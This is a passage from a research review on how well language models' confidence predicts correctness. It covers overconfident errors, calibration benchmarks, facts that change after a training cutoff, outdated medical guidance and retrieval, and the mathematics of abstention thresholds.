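Huang and colleagues looked for where the overconfidence arises by translating each layer's activations into the words the model would have favoured if it had stopped there. The wrong answer had almost no lead over the alternatives until roughly the last 15% of the layers. Correct answers followed nearly the same pattern, so the favoured words could not be used to detect errors early. This method shows only which words a layer favours, and a trained probe might still find other differences.

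Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The usual method keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap between the probabilities it gives the two answers, however wide the gap already is. When they capped that gap for answers the model had been unsure of, confident errors fell by up to 35.3% compared with the usual method. Five remedies that leave the model unchanged, such as cautious prompts and self-correction, removed at most about 8% of confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the correct answers.

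Post-training is not a single procedure, however, and its effects depend on when someone measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a larger model's correct solutions;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers;
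- on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities along the way.

One confidence score reflects how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few next tokens. It was measured before, during and after the model's reasoning. Before reasoning, a useful score should be higher for problems the model goes on to solve. Afterwards, it should pick out the better solutions from many attempts at the same problem. The test of this compared a majority vote over all attempts with a vote over the most confident 10%.

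| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the model trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident about problems it would fail than about those it would solve (AUROC below 0.5). After reasoning, it was the only one of the three models whose confidence improved the vote. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning gave the most useful score for stopping poor attempts midway. On one set of competition problems, abandoning low-confidence attempts raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% and used 30% of the tokens.

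These results come from one small model and four sets of mathematics problems, so the ranking of the three methods may not hold elsewhere. But they complicate the claim that post-training makes confidence unreliable, because the model that scored worst before reasoning scored best afterwards.

### Confidence and commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence, such as 90%, is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then stated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In the second phase, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to replace it with "I don't know".

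Kumaran therefore computed two AUROCs for each confidence score, one for predicting whether the answer was correct and one for predicting the later decision to commit, and subtracted the first from the second. If confidence mainly measured correctness, it should predict the decision only about as well as it predicts correctness, so the difference should be near zero.

The experiment tested eight models on four sets of questions. Four of the models reason at length before answering. Across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and answer format, the average gap for stated confidence was +0.16. The gap was close to zero for token probabilities, which Kumaran had first rescaled using separate questions. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better in the models that don't reason at length, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a scale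 of labelled levels and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated on a scale of 0 to 100.

Noise alone could explain why stated confidence predicts a model's decision to answer better than it predicts correctness. Suppose confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model answers whenever that estimate exceeds some level. The estimate would then predict the decision very well, because it determines the decision, but the noise would limit how well it predicts correctness.

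Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is just a noisy measure of token probability by removing the part that token probabilities could account for. If it were, only noise should remain. But the remainder predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In the reverse test, the part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't account for still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

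This argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. That is reasonable for models that answer directly but weaker for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of steps rather than concentrated in the answer's tokens. In four of the seven comparisons for reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did. Even so, the gap between commitment and correctness was positive in 15 of 16 cases for these models.

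Probes gave a similar result. Kumaran recorded the activations of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, just after it answered and before the prompt about abstaining. A probe on these activations predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence, the model's decisions to commit or abstain changed.

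Stated confidence carried some information about correctness, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.77 over the whole experiment. But a stated confidence of "90%" is a better measure of how likely the model is to stick with its answer than of how likely the answer is to be true.

### Errors on facts that the model can state correctly

A confident error may simply come from a false belief. If the training data had placed the Java Trench in the Pacific, high confidence in "Pacific Ocean" would be misplaced but easy to understand. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger case, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can state the correct one. An answer had to meet three conditions to count:

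1. The model consistently answers the original question correctly.
2. It gives a wrong answer when the wording around the question changes.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

*HACK*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, tests whether a model knows an answer by asking it each question six times. The model takes the most probable token at every step in one attempt and samples randomly in the other five. It counts as knowing the answer if all six responses match the answer key exactly. About 66% of the questions in one trivia collection passed, as did about 31% in a collection of real search queries. Fewer than 6% of questions got a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

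Six correct answers show only that the model can produce the fact in one setting. To check whether this amounts to knowledge, Simhi and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations for correct and wrong answers, then added it to the activations while the model answered. This procedure supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right one. On the trivia questions, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on "known" facts and 5–7% of the rest. The higher rate for "known" facts supports the six-answer test, although the procedure failed to correct most errors of either kind.

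The prompts that led to errors were mild. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one came from a child asking for help with a school project, and another, which included spelling mistakes, described two students who only needed to pass an exam. *HACK* based its main results on 56 prompts that were more natural and that human raters judged neutral. With a sample of these prompts, three pretrained models gave wrong answers to about 4–11% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

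Both papers set the threshold for high certainty at the value that best separates correct from wrong answers. This is the value that minimizes the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of correct answers below it. The calculation uses equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Wrong answers are rarer in practice, so without this balancing they would have little influence, the threshold would be lower, and confident errors would look more common.

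In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 10–40% of the errors on known facts had certainty above the threshold. *HACK* found 9–43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty (first-token probability, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy).

"High certainty" is relative here. When certainty was measured by token probability, the threshold for the pretrained Mistral-7B was only 0.5, and about 20% of its errors exceeded it. In the post-trained version, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Confident errors are a much smaller share of all answers than of errors. If a model is wrong on at most 11% of the questions it knows, and at most 43% of those errors are highly certain, it makes highly certain errors on at most about 5% of known questions.

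Highly certain errors don't appear to be random. *HACK* compared those a model made under different prompts and divided the number of shared errors by the number of distinct ones. For the pretrained Mistral-7B on the search queries, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 40.6%, against 13.6% for same-sized random selections of errors. Methods that abstain when certainty is low caught many errors in general but far fewer of the highly certain ones, while probes lost much less of their effectiveness.

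Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, investigated whether confident errors come from fragile internal states. If so, a small disturbance should move the model out of such a state, and testers could find these errors by adding noise. Okutomi had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 532 yes-or-no factual questions and state its confidence. The model was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8 on 21% of the questions, and these cases made up 58% of its errors.

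Okutomi then gave some of the questions to three open models, added small random changes to the numerical form of each question, and measured how far the final activations moved. Questions that GPT-4.1 mini had confidently answered wrong moved the activations about as far as those it had confidently answered right. In Llama-3.1-8B the averages were 17.1 and 16.8, and in all three models the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

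The result is consistent with errors that are both stable and confident, but the evidence is indirect because the errors were GPT-4.1 mini's, while the activations came from other models, which may have answered the same questions differently. A prompt that asked the models to check their reasoning reduced the movement in Llama-3.1-8B from 17.0 to 10.2 on average, but a steadier internal state doesn't show that the model's confidence has become more accurate.

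### Calibration on hard questions and in newer models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, ranging from translating a Palmyrene inscription to advanced mathematics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, reports accuracy and calibration error. This calibration error is similar to ECE, but it squares each gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

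Early models were likely to score poorly because contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had failed. A model could still have been well calibrated by stating low confidence. But GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 89 percentage points, so it must usually have stated a confidence of around 90%. GPT-5 answered 25.3% correctly with a calibration error of 50 points. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already reported much lower calibration errors in those two reasoning models than in their predecessors.

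On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, the leading model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. That error is much lower than GPT-4o's, but an overconfident model's calibration error falls when it gets more questions right, even if its stated confidence stays the same. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have an error of 87 at GPT-4o's accuracy and 35 at the leader's. The leader would get an error of about 39 by stating 94% confidence every time.

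Better calibration is possible at this level. The second-placed model has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of only 20, so its average stated confidence can't have been above about 67%. The third-placed model has almost the same accuracy, 46.4%, but an error of 51, so capability alone evidently doesn't determine calibration.

*ConfidenceBench* reaches a similar conclusion with 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been present, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score about 0.188. The best of 15 models from 2025 and early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of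 a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that did better. Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so they don't isolate overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

Confident errors persist in later models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies as agents that search for answers. Of the 167 wrong answers given with a numerical confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of at least 80, and 15 had a confidence below 50. A provisional re-marking of the answers lowered that 72% share to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

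In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models judged whether texts contained false or unsupported statements. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was at least 0.9 in 69% of its errors.

### How strongly confidence predicts correctness

The 69% figure is high partly because GPT-6 Sol was usually confident. It gave 88% of all its judgements a confidence of at least 0.9, so if its confidence had been unrelated to correctness, about 88% of its errors would have been in this group, rather than 69%. Judgements below 0.9 were roughly three times as likely to be wrong as those at or above it.

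The same is true of the post-trained models Huang and colleagues tested. Despite the increase in confident errors, 74–89% of the answers with a token probability of at least 0.95 were correct, compared with 22–34% of the remaining answers. A user who relied only on the high-scoring answers would have avoided most errors, but 11–26% of the answers they accepted would still have been wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, also found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy across 11 models.

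Some recent models are nearly calibrated on particular tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared two groups of models, one tested in June 2026 and the other in July. Most models in the June group were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Both were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but only by about 9 points on average, so their confidence was a weak guide to which portraits they had misjudged.

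On some tasks, confidence does not predict correctness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so high confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

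A study of open mathematical problems shows how much calibration and ranking can differ. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling and state a probability for each before trying. These probabilities are forecasts of success, not confidence in a finished answer. On the 87 suitable problems, the average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model settled nine (10.3%).

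The forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75% (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the high-forecast problems, but not to expect the model to solve most of them.

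## What happens to confidence when the facts change?

A confidence score that is accurate on the day a model's training data end can be far too high two years later, because the model does not reflect what has changed since. This can happen even if people keep asking the same mix of questions. How quickly it happens depends on the kind of knowledge.

### Three kinds of unstable knowledge

A correct answer can become wrong when the facts change, such as when a club dismisses its coach or a country elects a new president. Public records usually give the date of the change, so people can agree on when each answer was valid.

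In other cases, experts revise what they accept. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives examples from medicine and law. Doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers to heart attack patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. Beta-blockers presumably act on the body as they always did, but the accepted answer to "Should this patient take them?" has changed.

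On other questions, the evidence is still divided. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, concluded in 2011 that larger trials were needed to show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 it had concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses this pair of reviews to show how a verdict can change. A confident "yes" in 2011 would have gone beyond the evidence, even though later evidence gave it some support.

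Sorting questions into these kinds automatically is difficult. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a data set of facts that change to different degrees, uses the number of edits to a Wikipedia entry as a sign that a fact changes over time, and the number of reversed edits as a sign of dispute. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, point out that this method mislabels some stable facts, such as the director of a film, which stays the same however often editors rewrite the entry.

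### A score that stays at 0.95

A model's confidence comes from its training data, so later events leave it unchanged. A simple calculation shows how large the gap can become. Suppose a model gives answers a confidence of 0.95, and 95% of them are valid at the training cutoff. If each fact has a probability q of changing in any year, then

P(still valid after t years) = 0.95 × (1 − q)^t.

If an answer has a 0.95 chance of being correct at first, and the fact has a 20% chance of changing each year, the chance that the answer is still correct after two years is 0.95 × 0.8² ≈ 0.61. If the fact has only a 0.5% chance of changing each year, that chance is about 0.94.

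| Years since cutoff | Stated confidence | Valid if 20% change a year | Valid if 0.5% change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

By the third year, an answer about the fast-changing fact is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. No single corrected score would suit both kinds of fact.

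The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The score was calibrated at the cutoff for this kind of fact.
- The chance of a change is the same every year. This is a poor description of a president with a fixed four-year term.
- A fact is equally likely to change whether or not the model had it right.
- A change makes the old answer wrong for good, and wrong answers never become right. In reality, coaches sometimes return to their old clubs.
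- The question is about the present. "Who coached the team in 2020?" keeps its answer.

The assumption that a model is well calibrated at its training cutoff can be badly wrong. Llama-2's answer "Tuchel" was already outdated when the model's training data ended, and the models that Hossain and colleagues tested gave the former office holder a higher probability than the current one in more than half of cases. For such facts, the probability of a valid answer is already below 0.95 at the cutoff.

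*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found consistent differences in the confidence of six models between facts that can change and facts that can't. A model may therefore be less confident about who coaches a team than about which city is a country's capital. But that lower confidence comes from text written before the training cutoff, so it doesn't change when a particular coach later leaves.

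### How an outdated answer key hides the problem

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, measured this effect on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Between 2018 and 2021, 48% of the correct answers changed. Zhang and Choi tested two systems trained on the 2018 answers. T5 answers from memory, while DPR first retrieves passages from Wikipedia, here an old copy.

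| System | Answer key | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2018 | 36.0% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| T5 | 2021 | 17.4% | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| DPR | 2018 | 37.9% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| DPR | 2021 | 17.1% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The two rows for each system differ only in the answer key. A tester in 2021 who used the 2018 key would have reported about half the true calibration error. The old key also makes abstention look safer than it is. A confidence threshold that gave 55% accuracy against the 2018 answers gave only 27% for T5 and 22% for DPR against the 2021 answers.

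An answer key written at the model's training cutoff makes the model look better calibrated than it is, because both are out of date in the same way. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.95 confidence about facts that each have a 20% chance of changing per year. Two years later, 95 of the answers still match the old key, so the measured calibration error is zero. About 61 match a current key, which gives an error of 0.34.

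An outdated answer key can also make a newer model look worse than it is. One question set from 2023 lists China as the most populous country, so a model that gives the current answer, India, is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked this set and four others that researchers often use to test factual accuracy. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions were outdated, depending on the set.

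Eight models then answered the questions. In 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive cases, a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because its answer didn't match the key. A well-calibrated model would look overconfident on these questions. The percentages are approximate because an automatic search supplied the current answers, and human reviewers found that about 90% of a sample of these answers matched the retrieved evidence.

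A calibration figure therefore needs dates for both the answer key and the model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, for example, limits its conclusions to the model versions and evaluation dates it recorded.

Zhang and Choi also tried to correct the scores. They trained a small model to predict how long a statement will stay true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" stays true for four years. If more time than that has passed since training, the system lowers its confidence. This reduced calibration error by 50–60% without using any new information about what had changed.

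### Can a model's internal state reveal outdated knowledge?

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a warning sign inside the model. They took dated records from Wikidata, a public database, showing who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations and owned companies. They turned these records into 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Each question concerned a particular year between 2010 and 2026.

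A fact counts as drifted for a given model if the recorded answer at the model's training cutoff differs from the answer in April 2026. The label describes the fact, so it applies even if the model never knew the old answer.

Eleven existing methods, including token probability, semantic entropy and hidden-state probes for truthfulness, were almost useless for picking out the drifted facts. Their average AUROCs across six models ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. A new probe, trained to recognise drift, reached 0.80 to 0.93 depending on the model.

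Most questions about drifted facts were about years after the cutoff, so a probe could do well just by reading the year. When Elbadry and colleagues included all years, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. The lower figures of 0.80 to 0.93 come from using only years after each model's cutoff year, where the year is a much weaker clue. The researchers also put all questions about the same fact in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising facts.

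A model whose data end in September 2022 can't contain news of a change in 2024. The probe must therefore pick up signs that a fact was likely to change, and the simplest such sign is how often it had changed before. To see how far that alone would go, the researchers built a score that uses nothing from the model:

score = 1 − e^(−ρt),

where ρ is the average number of recorded changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years since. With 0.2 changes a year, the score after two years is 0.33. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this formula had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe. The probe evidently draws on more than past turnover. But for someone without access to a model's activations, the formula is useful too, because counting past changes predicted drift better than any of the confidence measures did.

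In another test, Elbadry and colleagues gave the same questions to two models, one with a training cutoff before the answers changed and one with a cutoff after. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of comparisons, which suggests that the probes' scores depend on what each model has learned, not just on the question. Some comparisons used up to 985 questions, more than the fifth of the data reserved for testing, so they may include facts that the probes were trained on.

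### Drift and uncertainty inside the model

A probe like this one measures how far a model's activations lie along a particular direction. The drift probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, and every cosine between the drift probe and either of the other two was at most 0.09 in absolute value. If drift were a form of uncertainty, the drift and uncertainty probes should have pointed in similar directions.

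The angle alone is weak evidence because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are usually close to perpendicular. The correctness and uncertainty probes were also nearly perpendicular, although their scores were clearly correlated.

A better test was to remove the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrain the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. The drift signal therefore doesn't depend on those two directions, though it might still overlap with uncertainty in ways a linear probe can't detect.

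### Choosing which answers to check

Elbadry and colleagues then simulated a system that can look up only 20% of its answers. Each method ranked the questions, and the system looked up the answers to those at the top.

| Method of choosing | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| First-token entropy | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
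| Drift probe | 63% |

With the drift probe, 76.5% of the final answers were correct, compared with 73.0% for first-token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over the first word) and 71.7% for random choice. Every lookup in the simulation returned the correct answer, so a system using a real search engine would gain less.

First-token entropy did much better here than expected from its near-chance AUROC. A second experiment with four of the models counted only errors in which the model named a real former or current holder. The drift probe caught 66% of the outdated answers on average in that experiment, and no confidence-based method caught more than 34%. The probe did better than the confidence-based methods in both experiments, but how much better depends on which errors researchers count.

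The six models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their cutoffs ranged from September 2022 to June 2024. They often didn't give the old answer either. When Llama-2 was wrong about a drifted fact, it named a recorded former holder 355 times and someone with no match in the records 864 times. A larger model would probably have learned more of the former holders, so outdated names might make up more of its errors. Whether its confidence would detect them better is untested.

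### Medical knowledge

Changes in office holders are easy to track because the records are clear. Three medical benchmarks test knowledge that experts revise, but they measured only which answers models chose, not how confident the models were.

Vladika and colleagues built MedRevQA, a collection of 16,501 questions, from the conclusions of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. The correct answer to each question is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A second collection, MedChangeQA, contains the 512 questions whose verdict changed in a later review.

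In MedChangeQA, 237 medical questions that had lacked enough evidence gained a definite answer. Another 160 went from a definite answer to "not enough information", and the other 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted". For the 160, the valid answer today is that nobody knows, but a model that has learned the older review may give a definite answer instead.

Eight models answering without search gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions in MedChangeQA. A model choosing at random among the three verdicts would give the outdated one a third of the time, so these figures are not as bad as they look. The models also scored only 26 to 35 out of 100 against the latest verdicts, on a measure that weights each verdict equally. This suggests that they knew little about these questions, including the old verdicts.

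Over all 16,501 questions, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Most of those years fall well before the models' training cutoffs, so the cutoffs can't explain the whole decline. OLMo 2, one of the eight models, has public training data, which mentions older reviews more often than recent ones.

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models reject advice that contradicts current guidelines. To build the benchmark, DriftMedQA, the researchers took 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes, wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each, and placed both versions in clinical scenarios, 4,290 in total.

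GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the outdated ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 28%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated ones. All seven models sometimes endorsed both versions of the same recommendation. Even the most consistent model did this in 34% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one version.

The researchers invented the outdated versions, so the models can't have learned them from old guidelines. The results may therefore reflect more of a tendency to agree with plausible advice than a memory of outdated advice.

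In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TempoMed-Bench from real changes in medical guidelines. They compared successive versions from the same organisation and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. The options include the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

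GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Small models chose the outdated one up to 27% of the time. The models also did poorly when Guan and colleagues asked what an older guideline had recommended. Their accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidelines.

Accuracy declined roughly linearly with the guideline's publication year, with no sharp break at the training cutoff. The cutoff is therefore unlikely to be the only problem, because accuracy should then have stayed level for guidelines published before it and dropped for later ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidelines appear more often in the training data than new ones, which fits what Vladika and colleagues found in OLMo 2's data.

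This changes how to read the simple calculation, because a model's knowledge of a revised guideline can be weak well before the cutoff. A score of 0.95 that is calibrated over all medical questions may therefore be too high for the newest guidance from the start. However, the benchmarks don't include confidence scores, so they don't show whether models are also less sure of recent guidelines. If they are, their confidence would reflect part of the decline.

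### Does web search solve the problem?

A model can look up who coaches a team instead of relying on what it learned in training. Many assistants now search for documents and use the text they find to answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

Giving a model current documents can correct nearly all of its wrong answers. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models up-to-date text for 87 medical questions, the models correctly answered 97–100% of the questions they had failed without it, and none of their correct answers became wrong.

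The same researchers tested what happens when the text is outdated. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, each with a dated official source. To isolate the harm caused by retrieval, they counted only questions that a model answered correctly without added text. They then added a single outdated recommendation, labelled with its year, and asked again.

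On the medical questions, the outdated text overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The increase is partly because the models were following that instruction, so the lower rates better indicate what would happen in ordinary search, although they are based on only 53 and 51 questions.

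Larger models were not reliably safer. When instructed to follow the document, four open models of up to 72 billion parameters lost from 17% of their correct answers in software to 91% in medicine. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without any document. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

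These tests are harsher than a normal search, which usually returns several documents, some of them current. Guan and colleagues tried two sets of medical search tools on TempoMed-Bench. For questions about current guidelines, one set raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and the other lowered it by 3.2. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by little more than a point either way. In one failure they describe, the tools found the right guideline, but a general web search added other documents, and the model still answered wrongly.

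A model can endorse contradictory recommendations even when it retrieves only from current documents. When Wu and colleagues let models retrieve from a collection that held only current recommendations, the share of relevant pairs in which Llama-3-8B endorsed both versions of a recommendation rose from 45% to 70%. Combining retrieval with training that rewarded current advice lowered the share to 26%.

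Researchers have disagreed about whether answers about changeable facts are especially hard to correct with retrieved text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in experiments with *DYNAMICQA*, retrieved text changed a model's answers less readily for facts that change often than for facts that never change. Fierro and colleagues had found the opposite.

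Dey and colleagues repeated both studies and applied each one's method to the other's data. The finding that changeable facts are easier to update held under both methods on Fierro and colleagues' data, while the results on *DYNAMICQA* were mixed. Since *DYNAMICQA* labels some stable facts as changeable, the evidence favours Fierro and colleagues' finding. Easy updating is encouraging when the retrieved text is current, but a model that updates easily may also accept outdated text.

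### Publication dates and expiry dates

A model might avoid outdated answers by detecting that a document is old. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 recommendations that were later reversed. They showed a model each old recommendation twice, once with the current date given as one when it was still valid and once with a later date when it was not. The score was the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later date, so a model that always switched at the right time would score 1.

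Four models scored between 0.04 and 0.14 when the prompt gave only the dates. When it also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, the two larger models scored between 0.94 and 1, and the two smaller ones between 0.18 and 0.42. The larger models could apply an expiry date but seldom worked one out themselves. This is partly because the dates alone don't provide enough information, since a document from 2015 may still be valid in 2026.

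Search systems can also use dates to rank documents before the model reads them. In a test with one current and two outdated documents for each question, a ranking that combined relevance with recency reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The ranking helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

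## How does a system decide when to abstain, and what can the rule guarantee?

A system that can't check an answer can still withhold it. It should decide based on how likely the answer is to be correct and how much harm an error would do.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it has an expected score of

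p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

This is better than abstaining when it is above 0, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. If the penalty for an error is three times the reward for a correct answer, L = 3 and t = 0.75, so the system should answer at 0.8 and abstain at 0.7.

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only above (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
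| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

When L = 0, a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so guessing always pays.

A designer can also choose the threshold, t, first. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) award 1 − t points for a correct answer and deduct t points for an error. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and an error loses 0.85, which is the same rule with L ≈ 5.7.

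C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule for a machine that sorts patterns into classes. The machine should reject a pattern when the probability of its most likely class is below a fixed threshold. No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer patterns. Any other rule that accepts the same number of patterns must accept some below the threshold in place of some above it, which adds errors.

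Chow's result assumes that the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later study of remote-sensing images, shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. The earlier example of 1,000 answers, all with a confidence of 0.9, shows why this can help. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the system answers every question and scores 900 − 3 × 100 = 600. But its accuracy on the 200 questions about changing matters is only 62%, so those answers lose 104 points. Abstaining on all of them would raise the score to 704.

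L can also be hard to choose. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting a penalty for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They suggest choosing an acceptable error rate instead, then answering as many questions as possible without exceeding it.

### Coverage and selective risk

This approach relies on coverage and selective risk, which have simple formulas:

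coverage = P(the system answers)

selective risk = P(the system answers and is wrong) ÷ P(the system answers).

Suppose a model answers ten questions and we rank its answers by confidence, highest first. The answers at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10 are wrong. As we lower the confidence threshold, the system releases one more answer at a time.

| Rank of last answer released | That answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
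|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | Correct | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | Correct | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | Correct | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | Correct | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | Correct | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

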